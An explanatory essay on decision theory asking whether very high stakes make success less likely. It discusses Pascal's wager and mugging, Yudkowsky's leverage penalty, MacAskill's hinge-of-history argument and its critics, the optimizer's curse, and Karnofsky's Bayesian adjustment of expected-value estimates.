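# Whether very large stakes make successful intervention on a problem less likely

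## What would it mean for stakes to affect the chance of success?

People choosing a problem to work on or fund usually ask how much depends on solving it and how likely anyone is to solve it. Decision theory treats these as separate quantities and multiplies them, but people often conflate them in ordinary conversation. For example, some people conclude that a project to prevent nuclear war or human extinction will fail simply because its aim is so large. Whether that inference is sound depends on probability theory, psychology and the historical record.

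Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will hit Earth in twelve years, and engineers propose to deflect it by ramming it with a spacecraft. The push needed depends on the asteroid's mass, its speed and the time left, so it is the same whether the impact site is empty desert or a city of ten million people. Someone who gives the desert mission a 60% chance of success and the city mission 5%, with the same spacecraft and crew, needs a reason for the difference other than the mechanics. The higher stakes might make the crew panic, which would lower the chance, or lead the government to triple the budget, which would raise it.

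### The terms

The *stakes* of a problem are how much better things go if someone solves it than if no one does. They are ten million lives in the city version and close to nothing in the desert version. The *chance of success* is the probability that the whole effort on a problem solves it or a stated part of it. The choice of part matters because a team might have a 60% chance of nudging the asteroid but only a 20% chance of making it miss.

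A *marginal contribution* is the change in the chance of success that one more person, or one more unit of money, makes. *Tractability* is the expected share of a problem that a given proportional increase in resources, such as a doubling, would solve. A problem can have a high chance of being solved but low tractability. For example, if a well-funded team will almost certainly finish next year, doubling its budget may add almost nothing.

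The doubt about large stakes comes up most often in discussions of *existential risks*, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. It also comes up in discussions of *Friendly AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an AI of greater than human ability whose goals are, and stay, good for humanity. The stakes can include people not yet born. Ten billion lives a century for a billion years comes to 10^17 lives, and people are suspicious of numbers that large.

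If *p* is the chance of success and *V* the stakes, the expected gain from the whole effort is *p* × *V*, and one more contributor who raises *p* by Δ*p* adds Δ*p* × *V*. Everyone agrees that these products grow with *V*, but people disagree about whether *p* or Δ*p* shrinks as *V* grows, and why it would.

### Three ways stakes and success could be linked

Large stakes might justify a low prior, meaning a low probability of success before anyone considers the specific evidence. One reason is that problems with large consequences tend to be large in other respects. A bigger asteroid kills more people and is also harder to move, both because of its mass. A prior based on stakes therefore substitutes for information that people could obtain, such as the mass. Once engineers know the mass, the death toll doesn't help them estimate the mission's chance of success.

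The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, compares how much the prior probability of success falls with how much the stakes rise. Saving 100 million lives is harder than saving 100, but it saves a million times as many people. On expected value, the larger project is worse if it is ten million times less likely to succeed, and better if it is only 100,000 times less likely. He admits that evidence on such a general question is thin. He cites Norman Borlaug's work on crop yields, which by one estimate saved more than a billion people from starvation, and Viktor Zhdanov's part in starting the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox. These examples show that very large successes happen, but not how often equally ambitious people fail, because Borlaug and Zhdanov were selected for having succeeded.

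That is a *selection effect*, a pattern that comes from how someone picked the cases. Selection can also make high-stakes problems look harder than low-stakes ones. Imagine 100 problems with high stakes and 100 with low stakes, half of each group easy and half hard. Because people put more effort into the high-stakes problems, they solve all 50 of the easy ones, but only 10 of the easy low-stakes ones. Every high-stakes problem still open is then hard, compared with 50 of the 90 open low-stakes problems, or about 56%. Someone who surveyed only the open problems might conclude that high stakes make problems hard, although both groups started with the same mix of easy and hard problems.

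This is still a reason for caution for someone choosing among open problems today, since those are the only ones available. But the evidence that success is less likely comes from the history of failed attempts. If hardly anyone has tried to solve a high-stakes problem, this reasoning gives no grounds for lowering its estimated chance of success.

Stakes might also causally affect the people doing the work. A surgeon's hands may shake more when the patient is her own child, and a ministry may hide its mistakes when a war depends on its work. But high stakes also attract money, talent and patience. This causal link is the only one in which the city itself changes what happens to the asteroid, and it is not obvious in advance whether the change helps or hurts.

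Each link calls for a different response. Specific evidence about the problem ought to override a low prior. If one suspects a selection effect, one should ask how the problem got on the list and who has already tried to solve it. Managers can try to fix a harmful causal effect by changing how the team works or what its members fear.

### Pascal's wager, and what is wrong with it

Critics of high-stakes projects often call them Pascal's wagers. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that someone who cannot know whether God exists should bet on God anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reconstructs the argument as a calculation of expected utility, in which one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Let *p* now be the probability that God exists. Betting on God brings an infinite reward if God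 exists and some finite result *f*₁ if not. Betting against brings finite results either way, *f*₂ or *f*₃. So:

- Betting for God: ∞ × *p* + *f*₁ × (1 − *p*) = ∞
- Betting against God: *f*₂ × *p* + *f*₃ × (1 − *p*), which is finite

In Pascal's argument, any *p* above zero leads to the same conclusion, whether it is one in two or one in a trillion, so an opponent who grants even a tiny chance has to accept it.

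The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason the same way. If one god rewards the belief that another punishes, the calculation no longer favors any one religion. A more technical objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Antony Duff and Alan Hájek, is that any fraction of infinity is still infinity. Tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on God therefore has the same infinite expected utility as betting on God outright. So does any other option, even going out for a hamburger, provided there is some small chance of ending up a believer afterwards.

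In *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2009) complained that some people object "Pascal's wager" as soon as they hear of a large payoff, and assume that the probability is tiny without checking. When he raised the possibility over lunch that physics might permit unboundedly long computations, someone asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. He heard the same reply in arguments about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them. In his view, Pascal's reasoning fails because the probability of one very specific God is tiny and equally large payoffs on the other side are just as probable, not because the payoff is large.

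This diagnosis needs a qualification, because a payoff can be at fault when it is infinite. The coin-toss objection depends on the infinite payoff and works at any probability above zero, even one in two. It fails with finite stakes, because tossing a coin over whether to launch the spacecraft is then worth half as much as launching it. The stakes of asteroids and wars are enormous but finite, and for problems like these Yudkowsky seems right to look for the fault in the probability.

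In a comment on a later essay, Yudkowsky's *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), for example, a reader estimated the chance that cryonics works by multiplying the probabilities of four steps: that preserving the brain's information preserves the mind (at least 0.95), that freezing keeps the information (0.8), that a future society can recover it (0.3), and that the provider lasts and someone bothers (0.2). The product is about 5%, though the reader acknowledged that the numbers were guesses. Another reader pointed out a missing step, dying in a way that permits good preservation, which lowers the total. Neither the original steps nor the added one includes the value of a longer life.

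The same essay recounts that, before anyone had built an atomic weapon, Leo Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to take nuclear chain reactions seriously. Fermi called them a remote possibility and, when Isidor Rabi pressed him for a number, said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. He didn't dispute Fermi's estimate, but he thought the stakes made it too high to dismiss. Yudkowsky thinks the estimate was too low, since nothing in known physics counted against a chain reaction, and he suspects that Fermi would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply. This is speculation about Fermi's motives, as Yudkowsky partly concedes. But it describes one way stakes can distort an *estimate* without affecting the chance itself, since someone who would rather not act can choose a probability low enough to excuse inaction.

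### The whole effort and one contributor

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up a whole effort's chance of success with one contributor's share of that chance, which is much smaller. Suppose an effort has a 20% chance of success and 10,000 contributors, and nobody would solve the problem without them. The average share is 20% divided by 10,000, or 1 in 50,000. The stakes enter the calculation only when this share is converted into expected lives saved, giving 20 if a million lives depend on the problem and 160,000 if eight billion do.

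*Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* ends with a note on this distinction. Yudkowsky refuses to plan around tiny probabilities, such as one in ten thousand, of huge payoffs, but he applies this rule to whole projects. In any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each added dollar raises the probability of success very little, and he doesn't consider that Pascalian. It would be Pascalian to assign a tiny probability to the entire route to a good outcome and then use the size of the payoff to end the discussion.

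Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most\*, small probabilities aren't pascalian*, defends small probabilities more directly. He proposes one in a million as a cautious line, above which nobody should dismiss a risk as Pascalian, and he argues from what people already do:

- Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still train every pilot for it, and nobody thinks the pilots are dupes.
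- The chance of casting the deciding vote in an election is roughly between 1 and 10 divided by the number of voters. In a very large electorate that falls below one in a million, and many people consider voting reasonable.
- An asteroid large enough to end civilisation arrives with a probability of perhaps one in a million to one in ten million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers keep watch.

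The average contributor's chance in the example above, 1 in 50,000, is twenty times Lewis's threshold. The effort would need 200,000 contributors before the average fell that low. Lewis allows that people may over-insure themselves, and that something different may hold at probabilities like 10^-60. He also notes that whether a risk clears any fixed threshold depends on how the risk is divided up. By his rough estimate, one careless road crossing carries a risk of serious injury of around eight in a million, and a lifetime of them carries far more. A reader of the essay suggested judging a probability by how well evidence supports it. A one-in-a-trillion figure from good orbital data deserves more trust than a one-in-a-thousand figure that somebody made up. This seems a better test than size alone, and it is hardest to pass for problems with no track record.

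Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, objects to the common practice of answering the Pascalian charge by pointing out that the danger is likely. (A Pascal's mugging is a variant of Pascal's wager with a huge finite payoff.) In his counterexample, God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The probability of hell is 50%, but handing over the wallet is still foolish because it almost certainly won't change anything. Thornley holds that the relevant probability is the probability that *you* avert the catastrophe. He argues that this is high enough for AI, since most people are about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. That is weak support for a probability, and he gives no figure. His logical point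 holds without this argument, since an asteroid could be certain to hit and destroy everything even if the rocket meant to stop it is useless.

If only the individual's chance counts, someone who ignores very small probabilities may ignore efforts that would almost surely work together. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Petra Kosonen (2023) imagines an asteroid and a large stock of cheap defences, each very unlikely to stop it. If there were a million defences, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of success, launching them all would have about a 99.995% chance of stopping the asteroid, yet anyone who discards chances as small as 1 in 100,000 would launch none. Kosonen concludes that people plausibly ought to consider what the group can achieve. A commenter on a summary of her paper replied that a person chooses only among their own options, and that the group's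 probability is not a feature of any of those options unless the person can influence the others.

The commenter has a point. In the same example, the first defence to launch adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of success. If the other 999,999 are certain to launch, the last adds less than 1 in two billion, because the asteroid has almost surely been destroyed already. The average share, one in a million, is far from both figures. To work out how much a launch would add, a defence's owner needs to know how many others will launch and how effective the defences are, and the number of people living under the asteroid's path doesn't help with either.

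## Is there a reason in principle to expect less success when more is at stake?

Fermi's ten per cent, which Rabi thought too high to dismiss, was an estimate about neutrons. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* quotes him from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 Fermi thought that uranium might just possibly release neutrons when it splits, and that a chain reaction could then perhaps follow. The possible deaths were a reason for him to investigate sooner, but they weren't evidence about how many neutrons a splitting nucleus gives off.

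Yudkowsky thinks the figure is too low. He doesn't count the lack of a demonstration as evidence against chain reactions, because nobody would have expected one by then even if chain reactions were possible. Learning that they were impossible would have required discovering some new physical fact. He adds, from memory, that Fermi also estimated that nuclear energy was fifty years away, two years before overseeing the building of the first nuclear pile.

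Fermi's defenders reply that nobody had yet measured how many neutrons each fission releases, and a chain reaction needs enough to set off at least one more fission. Herbert Anderson, who worked with Fermi in the laboratory, later wrote that nothing then known guaranteed that fission released any neutrons at all. Ordinary uranium also sits in the ground without exploding, which was mild evidence against an easy chain reaction. Yudkowsky answers that nature leaves behind materials that fall just short of reacting, and people can purify and concentrate them. But only three heavy isotopes have survived in quantity since the Earth formed, and of those only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction with slow neutrons. Given what anyone could know in early 1939, Fermi's estimate of ten per cent looks low but not foolish, and he had already proposed to Anderson that they measure the neutrons. Both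 sides argue from neutrons and isotopes, and neither appeals to the size of the explosion.

Yudkowsky also worries about low estimates that do depend on the stakes. Someone could have grouped Szilard with people who think the fate of the world depends on them, noted that most such people are mistaken, and assigned a lower probability to a chain reaction as a result. Szilard belonged in that group only because a chain reaction would matter so much, so nobody would have lowered the probability in this way if he had proposed a harmless laboratory curiosity on the same evidence.

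### A test for rules of reasoning

Yudkowsky tests rules like this one by asking whether following them would doom the planet if a high-stakes danger were real. If so, he rejects the rule. He argues that the point of reasoning is to find out which world we live in, so it can't start by ruling some worlds out. He sees no law that prevents a planet-wide danger from arising, or that prevents people from having a chance to avert it if it does.

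The test works against a rule that no evidence can overturn. If astronomers classify anyone who reports a deadly asteroid as a crank, and treat every further observation as more of the crank's self-deception, they will dismiss a real asteroid even when they see it through their own telescope. Better instruments won't help them. Yudkowsky is also right that large stakes and a workable solution are logically compatible, so the stakes alone don't show that a problem has no solution.

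How likely a solution is remains open, because people could face a problem that they can't solve. The test also assumes that people can tolerate the losses from false alarms. Suppose 1,000 planets receive a warning, only one of them is in danger, and acting always works. If all 1,000 act, they save one planet. If acting uses up 0.01% of each planet's value, the total loss is a tenth of a planet's value, and acting is well worth it. If it uses up 1%, the total loss is ten planets' value, and ignoring such warnings does better on average, although it dooms the one planet in danger. Yudkowsky recognises a version of this problem. He warns that someone who panicked at every 0.01% chance of something big would run into dozens of them and have no capacity left to deal with a danger that looked probable at face value.

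A rule that demands strong evidence can pass the test if the evidence comes in time, as it does for an asteroid that astronomers can track for twelve years but may not for a danger that gives no warning.

### Pascal's mugging

We may still need some rule that ties probability to stakes, because without one a stranger can talk a person who maximises expected value out of any sum of money. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a man who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a version that is easier to follow, summarised in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website. The mugger first asks his victim how likely he is to keep any promise at all, and the victim answers one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks for $20 now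 in exchange for $100 quadrillion tomorrow. The expected return is $100, so a victim who maximises expected value should pay.

One might reply that outlandish stories are improbable because they are complicated, but this penalty cannot offset arbitrarily large stakes. A standard way to make it precise halves the prior of a hypothesis for every bit, or binary digit, needed to describe it fully, so 20 bits reduce the prior by a factor of about a million. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, calculates that the mugger's story would have to take about 332 bits to describe to offset a promise to save 10^100 lives, which is plausible for a tale of wizards and simulated worlds. But the mugger can name a vastly larger number that takes hardly any longer to describe, such as a *googolplex*, which is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Offsetting that would take more than 10^100 bits, which is more than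 any story needs.

The puzzle therefore arises only with numbers far larger than any in ordinary life. Yudkowsky thinks that stakes of about 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, cause no special difficulty. He came to regret the name "Pascal's mugging" because people began to apply it to any charity with high stakes, whatever its chance of success.

### The leverage penalty

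In 2007, the economist Robin Hanson suggested another reason to doubt the mugger. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, he proposed assuming that the fate of enormous numbers of people has little to do with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. Yudkowsky calls the resulting rule a *leverage penalty*. It lowers a claim's prior in proportion to the number of people one could supposedly affect.

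The justification is a counting argument. Suppose each person's fate depends on a single decision by a single person. Then in a population of *N*, at most *N*/*X* people can each decide the fate of *X* people, so a person picked at random has at most a 1/*X* chance of being one of them. *Pascal's Muggle* has a looser version, in which ten people can share each decision and ten decisions can affect each fate. That raises the limit to 100/*X*, which makes little difference when *X* is enormous.

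If someone claims he can affect 10^16 people, the simple version gives his claim a prior of 10^-16. The expected effect is 10^16 × 10^-16, or one person. If he raises the number to 10^20, the prior drops to 10^-20 and the expected effect is still one person, so he gains nothing by exaggerating.

Evidence does change the result. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a claim by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1,000 raises the probability from 10^-16 to about 10^-13 and raises the expected effect from one person to about 1,000 people. Even odds require a ratio of about 10^16.

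| Number of people claimed | Prior | Expected effect before any evidence | Expected effect after evidence with a ratio of 1,000 | Ratio needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^-6 | 1 person | about 1,000 people | 10^6 |
| 10^16 | 10^-16 | 1 person | about 1,000 people | 10^16 |
| 10^20 | 10^-20 | 1 person | about 1,000 people | 10^20 |

Ordinary evidence can produce a ratio of 10^16. If someone tosses a coin 54 times and writes down the results, the exact sequence had a prior probability of about 1 in 18 quadrillion, yet anyone who watched now believes it occurred. The ratios from independent observations multiply, so eight observations that are each 100 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false give a combined ratio of 10^16. Eight arguments that all rest on the same assumption can't be combined this way, because one mistake could account for all of them.

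The penalty has to be at least proportional to the number of lives promised. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that if the probability fell more slowly than that number rose, the mugger could always win by naming a larger number. But if the penalty is exactly proportional, five dollars buys one expected life, which is a good bargain, and the victim can get a better one by asking the mugger to save a five-hundredth as many lives for a penny. The prior is then five hundred times larger, so the penny, oddly, also buys one expected life. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the penalty for complexity.

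### Refusing strong evidence

Yudkowsky's main objection to the penalty is that it can make someone reject even overwhelming evidence. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger answers a demand for proof by tearing a hole in the sky. His victim still won't pay, because overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take more evidence than human senses can take in. Later, a colleague shows the victim simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. He rejects those too, because if they were true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, which would give people alive today more influence than he can believe they have.

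The essay on Branwen's website gives the more familiar example of global warming. What people do about it now may affect hundreds of billions or trillions of later people. The penalty implies that they should initially put their chance of making a difference at one in hundreds of billions or less, which seems too pessimistic even to someone with little faith in climate policy.

Yudkowsky has a good reply for numbers that fit inside the known universe. He supposes, very roughly, that the future could hold 10^80 centuries of life and that about 10^11 humans have lived so far. The prior that these early humans are responsible for everything that follows is then about 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which anyone can get by looking around a room, because early humans on Earth see the things in it and hardly anyone else ever will. The same reply covers global warming,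 because people can easily confirm that they live while others are still burning coal. The reply assumes that things are as they appear. If later civilisations simulate this period many times, most of the people who seem to be looking around a room on early Earth are inside a simulation and may have less influence than they think.

That reply doesn't work for a googolplex, so Yudkowsky considers two others. In the first, the victim responds to the evidence without believing the mugger. If the torn sky is a billion times likelier when the mugger is honest, the expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion, whatever number the mugger named, and the victim should pay while still almost sure that it's a lie. Yudkowsky finds this a bit suspicious. He would rather give the second reply, which takes the torn sky as a sign that he had set the prior wrongly. People with well-calibrated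 priors should practically never see evidence of ten billion to one for something they had put at 10^-100, so if they do, they should reconsider the 10^-100. He admits that this departs from strict Bayesian reasoning, but nobody has the computing power to get every prior right in advance.

A 2017 response, *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence*, calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack" and proposes to split it into two parts. The first is a policy of not rewarding people for naming larger numbers, since anyone who pays muggers will attract more of them, and the second is to apply Bayes' rule properly. Someone who follows this advice cares more about 20,000 birds than about 2,000 if the figures come from mathematics that anyone can check, but not if a pamphlet's designer made them up. A commenter objected that, without a leverage penalty,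 the tiny chance that the mugger is honest still outweighs any worry about attracting more muggers. That seems right for a googolplex, but the simpler advice is enough for an asteroid because other astronomers can check the orbit.

### The hinge of history

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) uses a similar count to ask whether people alive today are unusually well placed to affect the future. He is challenging the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that we live during the hinge of history. MacAskill defines how influential a time is as the expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, instead of investing it. He tests the claim that people alive today are among the very most influential ever, for example the top million, out of an astronomical number who will ever live.

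His prior treats each person as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and at a billion people per century that makes 10^16 people. If humanity also settles a thousandth of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars at the same density, the total is 10^24. The chance of being in the top million is then 10^6 divided by 10^24, or one in a million trillion. With only 10^14 people, it is one in a hundred million.

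MacAskill calculates that raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a ratio of around three. The arguments that this century is special are informal and concern future events, and he doesn't see why they should be much stronger evidence than such a trial.

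MacAskill also finds the claim fishy. Perfect order is as likely as any other particular sequence from a shuffled pack of cards, but seeing it makes one suspect that nobody shuffled. He thinks someone who concludes that they live at the most important moment in history should suspect their own reasoning in the same way. An earlier version of his argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), gives rough numbers. If people in one past century out of a hundred had equally impressive evidence that theirs was the crucial time, the likelihood ratio for such evidence is at most about 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to 1 in 1,000. His estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, a range he admitted felt made up. The later chapter gives no figure, which *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* calls a shame.

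### Disputes about the prior

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, replied in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that its conclusion depends mostly on the prior, and that the prior is the wrong one. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of one set of values can each happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out later ones. Ord therefore wants a prior that declines over time. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule gives an event that hasn't happened in *n* periods a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for the coming century is roughly 1 in 2,000. But Ord prefers to count lives instead of years. Since about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, the chance rises to about 5%, or 2.5% on a variant of the rule that he likes better. Ordinary evidence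 could easily push either figure above 10%.

MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule goes wrong for superlatives. Under the rule, the first person ever to live would have to give himself a 50% chance of being the strongest person of all time, even if he knew that billions would follow. The result also depends on whether one starts counting from the first humans, the first mammals or the industrial revolution. Ord agreed that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, but objected that MacAskill's prior proves too much, because it leaves almost no chance of extinction in the next century by assuming a long future.

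Ord and MacAskill are partly estimating different things. Ord's figure is the chance that a decisive event happens soon, whereas MacAskill wants to estimate the chance that people alive now are the best placed to influence it. A decisive event could happen this century and be beyond anyone's control, so even Ord's 5% is not an estimate of how likely anyone is to succeed.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects to the assumption of a vast future. People who believe in the hinge of history usually mean that humanity might not survive it, so they can't assume 10^24 successors. When the size of the future is uncertain, one has to average the chance of being in the top million over all the possible sizes, and small futures contribute most to the average. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, that alone contributes 10% of one million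 divided by 7.7 billion, or about 1 in 77,000. This is thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's one in a million trillion. The mathematics is correct, but it gives believers in the hinge limited support, because nearly all of the increase comes from futures in which hardly anyone follows, and being in the top million out of 7.7 billion is not very remarkable. If 10^24 people do follow, the prior is still one in a million trillion.

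A stronger reply combines MacAskill's numbers with Yudkowsky's point about looking around the room. If the million most influential people all live before humanity spreads to other stars, among the first 10^11 people, then someone who learns that they are among those 10^11 can raise their chance of being one of the million from 10^-18 to 10^6 divided by 10^11, or 1 in 100,000. Knowing the date therefore raises the chance by a factor of ten trillion. The informal arguments then only have to show that early people have the most influence, which is easier. MacAskill has some sympathy with this, and lists earliness as evidence for the hinge, along with unusually fast economic growth and humanity still living on one planet, where it can cooperate more easily and die out more easily. But he replies that such facts would apply about equally to the next few centuries, so they don't single out people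 alive now.

### Rare positions and hard problems

Suppose the asteroid from the earlier example threatens a future of 10^16 people. The engineers' claim that they can save those people has two parts: that such an asteroid is coming while they have a rocket, and that the rocket will work. Before anyone looks at the sky, the first part is extremely improbable, and a prior of 10^-16 may be reasonable. Once astronomers have tracked the asteroid, their observations overcome that low prior. The engineers' 60% chance that the rocket will work is based on mechanics. To keep the chance of saving everyone near 10^-16, a sceptic would have to make the same mistake as the man who rejected the dark-energy equations, and insist for no mechanical reason that the rocket will almost certainly fail.

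MacAskill's measure is partly about solvability, since a time counts as influential only if people can do something about its problems. In his example, a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, was not influential. But his prior is about how people rank in influence, so the engineers might rank billionth among all the people who will ever live and still have a 60% chance of deflecting the asteroid. MacAskill concludes that altruists should generally invest their resources for a more influential time, not that present efforts will fail. That conclusion also depends on how long the effects of acting now would last.

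One counting argument, which philosophers call the Doomsday argument, does lower the chance of success itself. Suppose 10^11 people have lived so far, no one else will ever live if the mission fails, and 10^16 people will have lived in total if it succeeds. If each person is a random draw from everyone who ever lives, the chance of being among the first 10^11 is 100% if the mission fails and 1 in 100,000 if it succeeds. Bayes' rule lowers the engineers' 60% estimate of success to about 0.0015%, and a larger future population would lower it further.

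MacAskill avoids this result by also assuming that one's own existence is evidence for a larger population, in proportion to its size. This multiplies the odds of success by 100,000 and restores the 60% exactly. Philosophers still disagree about this assumption, but leaving it out has strange consequences. If the survivors agreed in advance to have so few children that only 2 × 10^11 people would ever live, the mission's chance of success would rise from 0.0015% to about 43%, even with the same rocket and asteroid. The Doomsday argument also concerns only people who are not yet born, so it gives no reason to change the 60% for a mission to save ten million people who already live in a city.

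## Should a very large estimate of impact be trusted less?

The engineers' 60% is an estimate, and so is any figure for how much good a project will do. If the figure is very high, the project may really be that good, or a mistake may have raised it. This is a reason to distrust very large figures even when honest, competent people produced them. How much to distrust them depends on how rough they are and which part of the calculation is rough.

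### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a funder compares three projects that are all worth nothing. Her estimates are unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average), but each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If she picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will average 0.85, so she should expect to be disappointed by that much. The decision analysts Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and used this example to explain it. With thirty worthless projects, the expected disappointment grows to about 2, because there are more chances for a large error.

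The curse weakens when some projects are better than others. If the three true values are 1 apart, the funder picks the best project 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this average from the 0.22 in the original paper after a consultant spotted an error in their simulation. If the true values are 3 apart, the average disappointment is almost zero.

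The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), points out that if all the funder's estimates are equally rough, the project with the highest one is still her best choice, and her only mistake is to believe the number. He compares this to the winner's curse in bidding, where the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the cost. Good measurement doesn't remove the problem, since *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in randomised trials that companies use to choose which product changes to launch.

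Picking the project with the highest estimate can lead to the wrong choice when some estimates are rougher than others, because a very rough estimate is the most likely to be highest by luck. High-stakes projects may be wrongly chosen for this reason if their estimates are especially rough, as they often are when nobody has tried anything similar.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, kept meeting people who thought that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support, because the stakes were so high that any imaginable chance of success would be enough. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he objected to ranking charities by such rough calculations. He argued that someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit shouldn't walk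 past because of a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

He illustrated the remedy with a website that ranks beers. A few perfect scores could easily be luck in a way that 200 very good ones could not, so the site adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

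Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used a more general formula, which Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worked out for him. The prior now covers how good actions of this kind generally are. It is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The estimate is *x*, and its error is also normal, with a standard deviation of *e*. Then:

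adjusted value = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

The adjusted estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the original estimate, with more weight on whichever is more precise. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted estimate is *x* ÷ (1 + *e*²), where *x* is the original estimate and *e* is the standard deviation of its error.

Charities can differ so much that it helps to measure their value in powers of ten. On this scale, 0 is a typical action, 1 is ten times as good, and 6 is a million times as good. Suppose someone estimates a project at 6. If the error is 3, so that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of a thousand, the adjusted value is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6, which is about four times as good as a typical action. If the error is 1, the adjusted value is 6 ÷ 2, or 3, which is a thousand times as good. The adjusted values differ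 only because the first estimate is rougher.

Karnofsky also applied the formula to Pascal's mugging, this time measuring value in ordinary units. He assumed that an estimate of *X* has an error of *X*, which makes the adjusted value *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the mugger does worse by naming a larger number. Under the leverage penalty, naming a larger number would have gained him nothing. Karnofsky thinks that people who assume a 99.99% chance that the mugger's claim is worthless, and then multiply the claim by the remaining 0.01%, only seem cautious, because a large enough claim still has a large expected value.

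This result depends heavily on the assumption about error. If the error stays at 1 however large the claim is, the adjusted value is *X* ÷ 2, which keeps growing with *X*. The formula therefore discounts estimates according to their error, and it discounts larger claims more heavily only when their error is also larger.

### Heavier tails

The formula also depends on the shape of the prior, and a normal distribution makes extreme values very rare. In Karnofsky's graphs, the estimate lies ten standard deviations above the prior mean. Steven Kaas (2013) calculates in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* that the prior is about 10^22 times lower there than at its centre. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on Friendly AI, paid for Kaas's reply and had an interest in the answer, but his calculation is correct.

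A prior with *heavier tails* makes extreme values more likely. The table compares the normal prior with a Laplace prior that has the same mean and standard deviation but whose tails fall off exponentially. Values are again in powers of ten.

| Prior | Chance that a true value exceeds 6 | Estimate of 6 with error 1 | Estimate of 6 with error 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in a billion | 3 | 0.6 |
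| Heavier tails | 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

The heavier tails raise the adjusted value of the precise estimate from 1,000 to about 40,000 times that of a typical action, but they barely change the rough estimate. Karnofsky's warning about rough figures therefore doesn't depend on the normal prior, but his scepticism about well-measured extreme values does.

There is evidence that extreme values exist. Kaas quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich ones. Under a normal prior in ordinary units, that would be practically impossible. Toby Ord, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, noted that some health programmes do harm and others pay for themselves, so neither a normal nor a log-normal prior (one that is normal in powers of ten) fits exactly. He still considers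 the log-normal a useful approximation.

Nick Beckstead, another commenter, replied that a few great successes don't refute a sceptical prior, just as a few shares that soared don't show that investors could have spotted them. The relevant measure is the benefit people could have expected at the time. This reply is fair for lucky discoveries but works less well for vaccination, because donors can use experiments and government statistics to establish in advance that the next dose is good value.

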